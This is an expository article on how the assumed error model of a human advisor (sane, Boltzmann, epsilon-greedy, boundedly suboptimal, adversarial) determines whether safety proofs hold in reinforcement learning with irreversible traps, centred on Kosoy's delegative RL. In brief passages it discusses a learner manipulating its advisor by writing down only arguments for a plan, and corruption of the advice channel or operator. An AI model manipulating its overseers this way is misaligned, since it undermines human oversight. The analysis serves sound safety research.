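# How the assumed error model of a human advisor decides whether a safety proof holds

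## Why a learner that can make irreversible mistakes needs an assumption about its advisor

In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner, or agent) chooses actions, observes what follows and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In most of the theory, the learner tries actions whose effects it does not yet know, and a theorem bounds how much reward it loses before it finds out what works. This is a bad method wherever a single wrong action can do permanent damage, as in surgery or spacecraft control. A small body of theoretical work therefore lets the learner ask a human advisor (also called a mentor, demonstrator or expert) for help. Several of these papers prove that the learner avoids irreparable harm with high probability. But advisors make mistakes, so each proof needs an assumption about how often the advisor errs and which errors the advisor makes. This assumption, the noise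 model, assigns a probability to each action the advisor might take, given the right action.

### Traps

A trap is a state from which the learner can never recover the long-run value it has lost, and an action that leads into one is a fatal error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two simple environments. In one, the learner earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The other environment is the same with a and b swapped.

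The learner can't tell the two environments apart at the start, so its first action is a guess. If it takes action a with probability q, it enters the trap with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so for any q, the chance of ruin is at least one half in at least one of the environments. The first action reveals which environment the learner is in, but if it is already in the trap, it can't use that information to escape.

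Marcus Hutter gave a version of this argument in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In his example, the first output leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. He concluded that no single system can do well in both environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

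Theorists measure the damage as regret, the expected reward a learner loses over T steps compared with a reference policy, usually the best possible one. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. (Kosoy uses an infinite number of steps and weights the reward n steps ahead by γ^n, with γ slightly below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T.) A learner counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per step then shrinks towards 0. For instance, regret of √T comes to 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 a step. In at least one of Kosoy's two environments, regret over 10,000 steps is about 5,000 or more, or at least about 0.5 a step, and this average does not shrink towards 0 over a longer run.

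A mistake can cause a large loss without being a trap. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Daniil Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) distinguishes irreversible actions from those that cause only a temporary loss, and a learner can tolerate many of the temporary kind.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that a learner can fail even when it always has the harmless option of waiting. The learner can either commit to an action or abstain for a certain reward of 0, and it observes the reward for committing only when it commits. Suppose the inputs are far from anything familiar, and committing either always gives a reward of 1 or carries a penalty proportional to the horizon T. A learner that never commits misses a total reward of T in the first case, and one that commits even once incurs the penalty in the second. Every algorithm therefore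 has regret proportional to T in at least one of the cases. The paper also gives a positive result without an advisor, but that result assumes that similar inputs give similar rewards and that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, so that enough of them are familiar.

### How standard guarantees assume the problem away

Most regret guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on the absence of traps, which are mistakes the learner cannot undo. A common assumption is ergodicity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains this as the condition that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so the learner can undo any mistake, given time. Other papers divide time into episodes and return the learner to its starting state after each one. Either assumption suits a learner that practises in a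 faithful simulator, where a crash does no harm. Kosoy objects that for some tasks no simulator reflects all the intricacies of the physical world, and a surgeon who makes a fatal mistake cannot start the operation again.

A less obvious way out is to compare the learner with the best policy available from its current situation. By this standard a learner in a trap performs perfectly, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues consider learners that are certain to approach optimal behaviour, in this sense, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, since some untried course of action might always turn out to be better. They prove that, if no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, every event you can name either happens eventually or becomes permanently impossible for the learner to bring about. The learner's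 own destruction is one such event, so with probability 1 the learner is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself if it tried.

Even sublinear regret is a weak guarantee when some errors are fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that it permits any number of harmful mistakes as long as the average loss per step goes to 0. A surgical robot that kills √T patients in T operations meets that condition. They instead require that the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run come arbitrarily close to the mentor's as the horizon grows.

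If traps exist, the learner needs a source of information other than trial and error. A designer can write down in advance which actions are catastrophic, or supply a policy known to be safe. Kosoy doubts that this would help much, because what people know about danger is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. She prefers to keep a person involved while the learner acts.

### Asking for help

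A learner can use an advisor through delegation or reported advice. In delegation, the learner hands over one decision and the advisor's action takes effect. Kosoy's learner does this by taking an action written ⊥, after which the advisor acts on the environment directly while the learner watches. This arrangement goes back to work by Clouse in 1997. With reported advice, the learner only hears what the advisor would do and can do something else. An advisor's fatal error is therefore always fatal for the learner under delegation, but with reported advice it does harm only if the learner follows it.

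Papers do not always distinguish delegation from reported advice, and they use "query" and "ask" for both. In the 2024 model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, a query is delegation, because the mentor's action counts as the learner's own for that step. In the 2025 paper, the learner hears the mentor's action before choosing its own. This is reported advice in form, but the algorithm uses it in both ways. When the learner is in a state unlike those it has asked about, it asks and copies the answer. In familiar states, it sometimes asks to keep learning, but takes the action it had already picked.

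Neither arrangement removes the need for an assumption. If the advisor reports "a" in the two-environment example, then a is safe if the advisor is competent, but fatal if the advisor has the two actions the wrong way round. The learner hears the same report in both cases, so it must still guess between two pairs: a is safe and the advisor is sound, or b is safe and the advisor is reliably wrong. Delegation makes the second pair worse, because the first request for help is fatal. Asking is useful only if something rules out the second pair or makes it improbable, and the learner cannot establish that by experiment, just as it could not establish which action was safe. In Kosoy's theorem, each of the learner's hypotheses is therefore a pair of an environment and an advisor's policy, and the condition on the advisor has to hold within every pair.

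### Five noise models

The conditions that theorists have imposed, or might impose, fall into five families. One example is enough to compare them. It is adapted from the discussion under an earlier post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a reader asked how an advisor who is merely more likely to choose better actions could avoid traps. Kosoy replied with an example that has three actions: one earns a reward of 1, one earns nothing for that round, and one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever.

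Call the three actions good, idle and fatal, and let c(x) be the loss from taking action x instead of the good one. Let c(idle) = 1 and c(fatal) = 100, which is roughly what a learner loses by falling into the trap with 100 steps left. Holding c(fatal) fixed keeps the arithmetic simple, but in Kosoy's version it grows with the horizon, and the theorem uses that growth. Let p(x) be the probability that the advisor takes action x.

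A sane advisor never takes the fatal action and takes the good one with probability above some positive number ε:

p(fatal) = 0 and p(good) > ε.

This is Kosoy's 2019 definition, simplified to three actions. It requires very little competence from the advisor, who may idle on almost 95% of delegations when ε = 0.05. The 2017 post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced the idea and dropped an earlier requirement that the advisor choose the optimal action more often than any other. In a comment on the post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the change as one step in a programme of starting from strong assumptions and relaxing them. That description fits the competence requirement, but the assumption about traps became stricter, because the earlier advisor could have a small chance of making a fatal error and the sane one has none.

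For a Boltzmann advisor, the chance of an action falls exponentially with its cost:

p(x) = e^(−βc(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−βc) over the three actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rate β measures how sensitive the advisor is to cost: at β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the advisor approaches perfection. With β = 0.1 the three weights are 1, about 0.905 and about 0.000045. The advisor therefore takes the good action 52.5% of the time, idles 47.5% of the time and makes a fatal error about 0.0024% of the time.

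An epsilon-greedy advisor slips at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake. On a fraction ε of occasions it picks uniformly at random among all n actions, and otherwise it acts optimally:

p(good) = 1 − ε + ε/n, and p(x) = ε/n for every other action.

The letter ε is standard both here, where it is the advisor's rate of slips, and in the definition of the sane advisor, where it is the minimum probability of a good action. With three actions and a slip rate of ε = 0.03, the advisor defined here takes the good action 98% of the time, the idle one 1% and the fatal one 1%.

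Someone who has only an advisor's average results to go on may be willing to assume no more than a ceiling δ on the expected loss. That makes the advisor boundedly suboptimal:

p(idle) × 1 + p(fatal) × 100 ≤ δ at each delegation.

If the ceiling δ on average loss is 0.48, the Boltzmann advisor meets it, because it loses about 0.477 on average, nearly all from idling. An advisor who never idles but commits a fatal error 0.48% of the time also meets it. A guarantee that assumes only this ceiling must hold for both advisors.

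Finally, an adversarial advisor errs wherever the error does most harm. In the unrestricted form, p can be any distribution and can change between delegations in response to everything that has happened, so the worst case is p(fatal) = 1. A milder form caps the number of errors at k. The model does not require a malicious human. Kosoy's post on delegative inverse reinforcement learning lists ways an advisor can become corrupt, including sabotage of the advice channel, manipulation of the operator, and replacement of the operator by someone else.

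### What 100 delegations cost

Delegating forever would forfeit about half the available reward, because the Boltzmann advisor idles nearly half the time. Kosoy gives this loss as the reason for having the learner take over at some point. But a learner with an ambitious task meets many situations, each with its own good, idle and fatal actions, so suppose that it delegates once in each of 100 of them. It must survive every delegation, so its overall chance of survival is the product of 100 separate chances. If the probability of a fatal error is a constant p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

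| Advisor | Errs, per delegation | Fatal, per delegation | Average loss | Risk of ruin in 100 delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane (ε = 0.05) | up to 95% | 0 | up to 0.95 | 0 |
| Boltzmann (β = 0.1) | 48% | 0.0024% | 0.48 | 0.24% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.03) | 2% | 1% | 1.01 | 63% |
| Boundedly suboptimal (δ = 0.48), worst case | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 38% |
| Adversarial, no limit, worst case | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100% |

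An advisor's overall error rate is almost useless as a guide to safety. The Boltzmann advisor errs about 24 times as often as the epsilon-greedy one, yet the learner that relies on it is about 270 times less likely to end in a trap. The advisor with the lowest error rate in the table, under 0.5%, leads the learner into a trap more than a third of the time. An adversary allowed one error in 100 delegations would do so every time.

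Average loss is not a much better guide to risk. The Boltzmann advisor and the worst boundedly suboptimal advisor lose the same amount per delegation, to two decimal places, but their risks differ by a factor of about 160. The Boltzmann advisor wastes 48 rounds in 100, while the other wastes none but occasionally makes a fatal error. Risk depends on which errors an advisor makes, and a record of past performance may give almost no information about that. In 100 decisions, the Boltzmann advisor will almost certainly make no fatal error, and the worst boundedly suboptimal advisor has a 62% chance of making none. Someone who watched the latter through a run without a fatal error would see 100 perfect decisions and would probably prefer it to the Boltzmann advisor.

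These risks arise under delegation. If the advisor only reports advice, the learner could ask the epsilon-greedy advisor the same question three times and act only on an answer it gives at least twice. If the slips are independent, at least two of the three answers name the fatal action about 0.03% of the time, and the risk over 100 decisions drops from 63% to about 3%. The learner needs to ask the sane advisor only once, because a single report from it proves an action safe. No amount of repetition helps with the unrestricted adversary. Repetition also doesn't help if the epsilon-greedy advisor's slip is really a false belief about the situation, because all three answers will then be the same.

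## The advisor never makes a fatal error

Many people are mediocre at a job they have done for years but have never made a ruinous mistake in it. A technician at a chemical plant might work slowly, do things in an inefficient order and put off maintenance, yet never open the one valve everyone on site knows to leave shut. In familiar situations, the technician doesn't even consider opening it. The case for assuming a sane advisor rests on people like this. The assumption also means the designer doesn't have to estimate a probability too small to measure. Kosoy adds that if people can already do a task, someone knows enough to avoid its traps, so the remaining problem is to transfer that knowledge to the learner.

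Her theorem applies to finite Markov decision processes, in which there are finitely many states and actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In its full form, the definition of a sane advisor given earlier sets two conditions for every state:

- The advisor takes only actions that preserve the highest long-run value still attainable from that state.
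- The advisor takes some action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons with probability above ε.

The first condition is stricter than "never does anything obviously fatal". If every available action risks a trap, and two actions differ only in that one has a 1% risk and the other 2%, the advisor must never take the 2% action.

The learner knows the states, the actions and the reward in each state, but not how actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. It starts with a list of N hypotheses, each of which pairs an environment with an advisor who is sane for it. The true pair must be on the list, an assumption called realizability.

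Michael Cohen, the first author of the paper on asymptotically optimal agents discussed above, suspected that the result in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* covered only ergodic environments. In a comment, he pointed to a step that assumes the learner can reach every state from the starting state. That assumption is weaker than ergodicity because it doesn't require a way back. The two-state trap in the previous section satisfies it.

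### How the learner decides when to ask

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, a standard method in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. At each step, it checks the action this policy recommends against every surviving hypothesis. If all of them give the advisor a positive chance of taking that action in the current state, the learner takes it.
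3. If even one surviving hypothesis gives the action a probability of zero, the learner delegates and watches what the advisor does.
4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it drops the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the check, or delegates if none does.

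In step 2, the learner checks an action against its hypotheses about what the advisor might do, without consulting the advisor. As long as the true pair remains under consideration, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor sometimes takes, and the real advisor takes only safe actions. The learner can therefore act safely in a state where it has never seen the advisor act.

In an example with the good, idle and fatal actions from the previous section, the learner doesn't know which of two actions, a and b, is good and which is fatal. Under hypothesis 1, a is good, and the advisor takes it 6% of the time and idles otherwise. Hypothesis 2 swaps the roles of a and b. If the learner draws hypothesis 1, its best action is a, but the advisor never takes a under hypothesis 2, so the learner delegates. Seeing the advisor idle doesn't help the learner distinguish the hypotheses, since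 both predict idling equally often. Once the advisor takes a, the probability of hypothesis 2 drops to zero, and the learner can take a unsupervised from then on. This takes about 17 delegations on average, and the learner's resulting policy is far better than the advisor's, which idles 94% of the time.

The proof that delegations are rare generalises this example. In the usual case, the learner delegates because the advisor has more than an ε chance of taking some action under the hypothesis the learner is following, but no chance of taking it under another surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so each delegation yields information of order ηε or more. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

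Step 5 introduces a risk unrelated to the advisor. The learner may drop the true hypothesis by bad luck, and then the check no longer protects the learner. The probability is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. Kosoy describes the threshold as a way to let the learner take calculated risks, since otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could keep it delegating.

### What the theorem guarantees

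Write T for the horizon 1/(1 − γ), n for the number of actions, and τ for the cost of a typical non-fatal error, measured roughly in steps' worth of reward. (Kosoy uses T for the length of an interval, which is L here.) Averaged over the N hypotheses, the learner's loss per step compared with the best possible policy is at most a constant C times the sum of four terms:

| Term | Loss it covers |
|---|---|
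| ηN | The learner drops the true hypothesis |
| τ/L | The learner ends an interval in a poor but recoverable state |
| √(L ln N / (ηT)) | The learner follows wrong hypotheses until the rewards expose them |
| L ln N (1/ε + n) / (η²T) | The advisor's non-fatal errors during delegations |

A lower threshold η shrinks the first term and inflates the last two, and longer intervals shrink the second term but also inflate the last two. The best compromise is to let η fall as T^(−1/4) and L grow as T^(1/4), which makes all four terms fall at the same rate. The designer therefore has to fix the horizon in advance. With these choices, and a further factor of N to cover the worst hypothesis instead of the average one, the corollary gives

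loss per step < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + n) × (τ + 1) / T]^(1/4).

Total regret thus grows only as T^(3/4), even though the environment contains traps. But the loss per step shrinks slowly, and halving its bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. Kosoy's earlier theorem, which assumed an advisor whose most likely action is always the optimal one, gave a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

The advisor's competence has little effect on this bound, which grows with the fourth root of 1/ε + n. Halving ε at most doubles that sum, so the bound rises by at most 19%. With ε = 0.05 and three actions, halving ε raises the bound by 17%, and making the advisor a hundred times less likely to take an optimal action only triples it. Competence has a larger effect on which horizons the corollary covers. The corollary holds only for horizons of at least N² ln N × max(1/ε, n)/(τ + 1)³, so once ε is below 1/n, halving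 it doubles the shortest horizon covered.

The number of delegations is also more sensitive. The probability that the learner delegates more than K times is at most C times the sum of the bracketed fourth root above and

(1/K) × [T × N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + n)³]^(1/4).

Here, halving ε can raise the second term by up to 68%. The fraction of steps that are delegated still approaches zero, because the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

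The number of hypotheses has a much larger effect. Loss per step cannot exceed 1, so the regret bound is informative only when it is below 1. Kosoy leaves C unspecified, but if C = 1, ε = 0.05, n = 3 and τ = 1, the bound falls below 1 at a horizon of about 2,000 steps for two hypotheses, 106 million for ten, and 210 trillion for a hundred. A learner may do much better than its bound, as in the example with 17 delegations. But a realistic list of hypotheses about a physical environment and a human being would be far longer than a hundred, and the theorem would then guarantee something only in the limit.

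### Why the probability has to be exactly zero

Suppose the designer of the two-hypothesis learner makes the advisor more realistic by giving it a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the fatal action under each hypothesis. If the learner draws hypothesis 1, it selects a. Under hypothesis 2, a is fatal, but the advisor still has a positive probability of taking it, so a passes the check and the learner takes it without asking. If the learner draws hypothesis 2, it takes b in the same way. It therefore enters the trap half the time, as it would with no advisor, although the advisor would do so only once in a billion times.

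In an online discussion, Cohen asked Kosoy whether there is no limit on the learner's probability of falling into a trap if the advisor falls into one with probability 10⁻⁹. Kosoy confirmed this. She said the result would be straightforward to extend to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with some probability δ far below ε, but that she had worked out the details only for δ = 0.

A natural way to do this is to replace zero with δ in the safety check, so that the learner acts only when every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor more than a δ chance of taking the action. An action that passes can't be fatal, because the advisor takes fatal actions less often than that. But delegation now carries its own risk, so δ has to be very small. The learner may need on the order of ln N/(ηε) delegations, each with a δ chance of ruin. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors,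 keeping that risk below 1% requires δ to be about 230,000 times smaller than ε. For ε = 0.05, the advisor could make at most one fatal error in about 4.6 million delegations, a rate too low for anyone to verify by watching a person work.

Cohen also wanted a guarantee, for programmers who don't know these probabilities, that limits how much more likely the learner is than the advisor to do something unsafe. Kosoy replied that the best regret bound requires knowing both δ and ε. A designer who doesn't know ε can assume a value that shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/T as the horizon T grows. The assumed value eventually falls below the true one, and regret per step still tends to zero. If the designer assumes ε = 1/√T, for example, the bound falls as T^(−1/8) instead of T^(−1/4). But the designer never knows whether the horizon is long enough for the assumed value to be below the true one,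 so there is no numerical guarantee for any particular run.

This method doesn't work for δ. An assumed δ has to be at least as high as the true one, whereas an assumed ε only has to be low enough. The permitted number of delegations grows with the horizon, so for any fixed δ above zero, the expected number of fatal errors among them eventually exceeds 1. Kosoy thought she could derive some relation between the learner's risk and the advisor's, but had not studied it. She attributed her stronger assumptions to her learner's more ambitious goal of outperforming its advisor, whereas Cohen's learner only has to imitate one.

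### Must the advisor already know every danger?

A person can avoid fatal errors in familiar situations because the dangers are known, but Kosoy's condition covers every state, including those that only the learner's plans would bring about. One reader asked her why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist, since judging which actions are catastrophic seems to require understanding much of the learner's model of the world.

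Kosoy agreed that an advisor might behave sanely when working alone but not when taking over halfway through a plan whose reasoning is hidden in the learner. To fix this, she proposed that the advisor write down the reasoning behind each plan in a diary before acting on it. The learner models an advisor who keeps a diary, so it has to keep one too. The reader gave the example of a learner building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that the advisor would never build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the learner wouldn't either.

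Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised the harder case of a complicated gadget that the advisor doesn't recognise as a self-replicating nanorobot. Kosoy again replied that the advisor wouldn't do anything weird and complicated without understanding it. She conceded that the diary was not a sufficient defence against manipulation, because the learner could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. Shah also asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the current version was roughly a more efficient way of doing that, with a very conservative reviewer.

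These answers require the advisor to refuse whatever is unfamiliar, rather than to know every danger. That is a more plausible assumption about a person, but it has to hold without exception. An advisor who occasionally approves a plan they only half understand may give a fatal action a small positive probability, which is enough to defeat the safety check.

Kosoy also suggests judging the advisor's sanity by the advisor's own beliefs about the environment instead of the true environment. An advisor who has never heard of some danger could then still count as sane. This weakens the guarantee, because the learner does nearly as well as possible only according to the advisor's beliefs, and may fall into any trap that the advisor believes is safe. Given those beliefs, building such a learner would still be the best available strategy.

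### Dangers that are already present

An advisor can also fail the first condition by being too slow. If a catastrophe could happen at any moment until someone prevents it, every wasted step loses some long-run value, which the condition forbids, so the advisor would have to respond perfectly. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls its requirement "unrealistic for humans in the real world" and notes that it rules out using the learner against catastrophes that the advisor can't already avoid.

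Kosoy weakened the requirement a few weeks later in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017). It divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. The advisor may lose long-run value at a small rate δ per step in dangerous states, but must still never make a fatal error in safe ones. In the cases of most interest, total regret is of order δ × m^(1/4) × T^(7/4), where m is the expected time the best policy takes to reach safety, so δ has to shrink quickly as the horizon T grows.

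The post illustrates the result with a search for a password. The advisor adds and deletes binary digits at random, and a catastrophe can occur at each step. When the advisor reaches the correct string, it recognises it and submits it with probability ε. It submits a wrong string, which is fatal, only with probability δ. A 30-digit password has about a billion possible strings. If the catastrophe rate is 30⁻⁵, or one in 24 million steps, a search of a billion steps would involve about 44 catastrophes, so the advisor is almost certain to fail. The learner has a fixed list of hypotheses about the password and uses the advisor to tell which is right. As the password gets longer, the learner's probability of catastrophe approaches zero, while the advisor's approaches one.

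However, the learner's probability falls only as the fourth root of the length. Ignoring constants, it is still 43% at 30 digits and reaches 10% at 10,000. The proof also still relies on zeros. The learner is designed for idealised hypotheses that leave out the small leak, and the proof then adds the harm the leak could do during the time spent in danger. This partly answers Cohen's question. A learner can survive small departures from zero if its exposure is short enough, but the post proves this only for dangerous states.

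### Harm that builds up from small errors

Kosoy has also shown that a sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments. In her counterexample, the learner can take action a, b or c, and earns nothing until it commits by taking c. It then receives rewards for as long as it waited before committing, and nothing after that. In one environment, the frequency of rewards equals the share of a among the actions before c, and in the other it equals the share of b.

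A single wrong choice between a and b loses about one step's reward, which isn't a fatal error, so an advisor who flips a coin between them until the right moment to commit counts as sane in both environments. The learner sees identical behaviour in both. By the time it can tell from the rewards which environment it is in, the fraction f of steps in which it took a can no longer change. It earns rewards at rate f in one environment and 1 − f in the other, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the reward it could have earned.

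No single action in this example is a trap, but together the actions do irreversible damage. The theorem excludes such cases by limiting the environment to a fixed, finite number of states, which can't record an unlimited count of past actions. Kosoy considered forbidding the advisor small losses far in the future, but thought this might be too strict.

### Later attempts to soften the condition

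*New paper* (2019), the announcement of Kosoy's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". Kosoy's main proposal for relaxing the assumption that the advisor never makes a fatal error is quantilization, which limits how far the learner's behaviour may depart from the advisor's. If no course of action may be more than 100 times as likely under the learner's policy as under the advisor's, the learner's chance of ruin is at most 100 times the advisor's. For example, if the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin over some period, the learner's is at most one in 10,000. This is the kind of ratio Cohen asked for, and it requires no sharp line between safe and fatal actions. But the learner has to forgo any plan, however good, that the advisor would almost never carry out.

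*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (April 2018) adapts the idea to Markov decision processes and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policy. The algorithm solves the planning problem but not the learning problem, in which the learner must also discover how the environment and the advisor behave. Kosoy expected that a learner could converge to the best policy within such a limit, but left this for future work.

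In 2021, Kosoy outlined a scheme called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, which aims to leave users no worse off, in their own expectation, than if they had worked alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains that the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail over the next hour, day or month without further help. The learner makes short departures from the user's normal behaviour that should improve these forecasts, and relies on the user's low reported chance of failing soon to limit the risk of each departure. Kosoy considers these assumptions weaker than those of delegative reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post pointed out that the user's forecasts must still be well calibrated, so the user may now make fatal errors but has to know roughly how likely they are.

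## Costly errors are exponentially rare

The Boltzmann model assumes that each extra unit of harm an error would cause cuts the chance of making it by the same factor. This reflects a common habit of taking more care when more is at stake. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong brand of vitamins a few times a year may go a whole career without dispensing a lethal dose, because people double-check dangerous drugs and rarely double-check vitamins. A designer who assumes this model doesn't have to believe that anyone's chance of a fatal error is exactly zero. The advisor can also make small errors often, like the one in the first section who idled nearly half the time.

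### Where the exponential comes from

The formula traces back to experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the answers became more random as the difference shrank. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Under this rule, the relative chance of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on which other options are available.

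If the strengths in Luce's rule are payoffs, adding the same amount to every payoff can change how often a person picks each option. With payoffs of 1 and 2, a person picks the first option a third of the time, but adding 10 to both payoffs raises this to 48%. Economists avoid this problem by using the exponential of each payoff as its strength, so that only the differences between payoffs matter.

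Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains why the function has to be exponential. Suppose the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and that a is worth 1 more than b, and b is worth 1 more than c. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. So if a difference of 1 makes the worse action half as likely as the better one, a difference of 2 makes it a quarter as likely, and a difference of 10 about a thousandth as likely. The argument needs at least three actions, because two actions give only one set of odds. Pitis uses it to decide how an artificial agent should choose, so it isn't evidence about people.

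The same paper describes a flaw in Luce's rule, which counts paraphrases of an answer as separate options. If ten of eleven equally good answers are paraphrases of one another, the rule gives those ten a combined probability of 91%. It would likewise inflate the probability of any advisor error that can be made in several equivalent ways. In the three-action example with β = 0.1, splitting the idle action into ten equivalent ones would raise the predicted chance of idling from 48% to 90%, but a person seems unlikely to idle more just because there are more ways to do it.

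Another derivation starts from noisy perception. In the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 theory, a person forms an impression of each option's value, blurred by random noise, and takes whichever seems best. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that this theory matches Luce's rule for choices among both pairs and triples only if the noise follows a double exponential distribution. In all the versions he considers, every option has a nonzero probability of being chosen, so none of them allows a sane advisor.

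Game theorists needed a theory of mistakes for a different reason, to choose among the several equilibria that many games have. Reinhard Selten had proposed discarding those that don't survive small random slips. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, went further with proper equilibrium, in which a player's worse mistakes must be far less likely than milder ones. He didn't explain why players would err this way, as van Damme and Weibull (2000) point out in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built the errors into the equilibrium itself. In their model, players choose better strategies more often than worse ones and expect everyone else to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the exponential version to data from a range of experiments.

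The derivation closest to the pharmacist's habit assumes that care takes effort. In van Damme and Weibull's model, a player can make a slip less likely by taking more care, but the effort required grows without limit as the chance of a slip approaches zero. The player therefore stops when further care would take more effort than it is worth. Slips with worse consequences become rarer, but none becomes impossible. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, show that one particular measure of effort gives exactly the Boltzmann formula.

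Other costs of effort give very different formulas. In one of van Damme and Weibull's examples, the chance ε of a slip that would cost c satisfies

1/ε − 1 = c/δ,

where δ is the weight the player puts on effort. For large c, the chance falls only in proportion to 1/c. Compare two people who both slip once in 100 times when a slip costs 1. When it costs 100, the person in this example slips about once in 9,900 times, and someone who follows the Boltzmann formula slips about once in 10²⁰⁰ times. (With Thurstone's original assumption of normally distributed noise, the chance would be below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰.) All three rules fit the idea that people attend to what matters, and a record of cheap mistakes alone could hardly tell them apart. The exponential is an extra assumption, and it matters most for the errors that nobody observes.

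### How the learner uses such an advisor

The advisor in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's 2017 post, knows how the environment works and which outcomes are valuable. The learner knows neither and never sees a reward, so it has to infer from the advisor's choices what to aim for and what to avoid. Each of its hypotheses combines an environment, a reward function and an advisor. The environments can be far more general than the finite Markov decision processes covered by Kosoy's 2019 theorem.

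The post scales rewards so that the most a learner could earn over the whole horizon is at most 1. Let L(x) be the share of this total that is lost by taking action x and behaving perfectly afterwards. The main condition on the advisor is

p(x) ≤ e^(−βL(x)) × p(the advisor's most likely action).

An exact Boltzmann advisor meets this condition, as does any more careful one. The condition requires the advisor's most likely action to be optimal, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* later called "a rather strong assumption".

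For a list of N hypotheses and a horizon T, the learner works as follows:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all the hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step.
2. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to T^(−1/3) or below.
3. For each action, it averages the loss L over the surviving hypotheses.
4. If the smallest of these averages is below a threshold of T^(−1/3)/β, it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

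This learner can cope with the one-in-a-billion chance that defeated the safety check in the previous section, because it weighs probabilities and doesn't need any of them to be zero. If a is equally likely to be good or fatal, its average loss is about one half, which is far above the threshold. The learner therefore asks the advisor, even though the advisor has some chance of taking a under every hypothesis. Once the learner sees the advisor take a, the hypothesis that a is fatal becomes extremely improbable.

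Kosoy also allows the advisor to become corrupt, for example through manipulation, as long as a good policy could avoid this for a long time. But until it is corrupted, the advisor must act as if the learner would behave as badly as possible after the corruption. Kosoy considers this assumption much too strong, because the learner might by then know enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

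### Why β must grow faster than T^(2/3)

By the theorem, the learner's total loss, as a share of the value at stake, tends to zero as T grows, provided β grows faster than T^(2/3). The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the loss from acting alone against the loss from delegating. To see how, we can replace the threshold with T^(−s)/β and leave s open for now. Constant factors and the number of actions don't affect the exponent.

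**Acting alone.** The learner acts on its own only when it expects to lose less than T^(−s)/β. About T steps count towards the total, so the loss from acting alone is at most about

T × T^(−s)/β = T^(1−s)/β.

The advisor makes an error of size L with probability at most e^(−βL), so that error adds at most L × e^(−βL) to the expected loss from one delegation. This product is largest at L = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ). Larger errors are too rare to add more, and smaller ones do too little harm. The expected loss from one delegation is therefore at most about 1/β.

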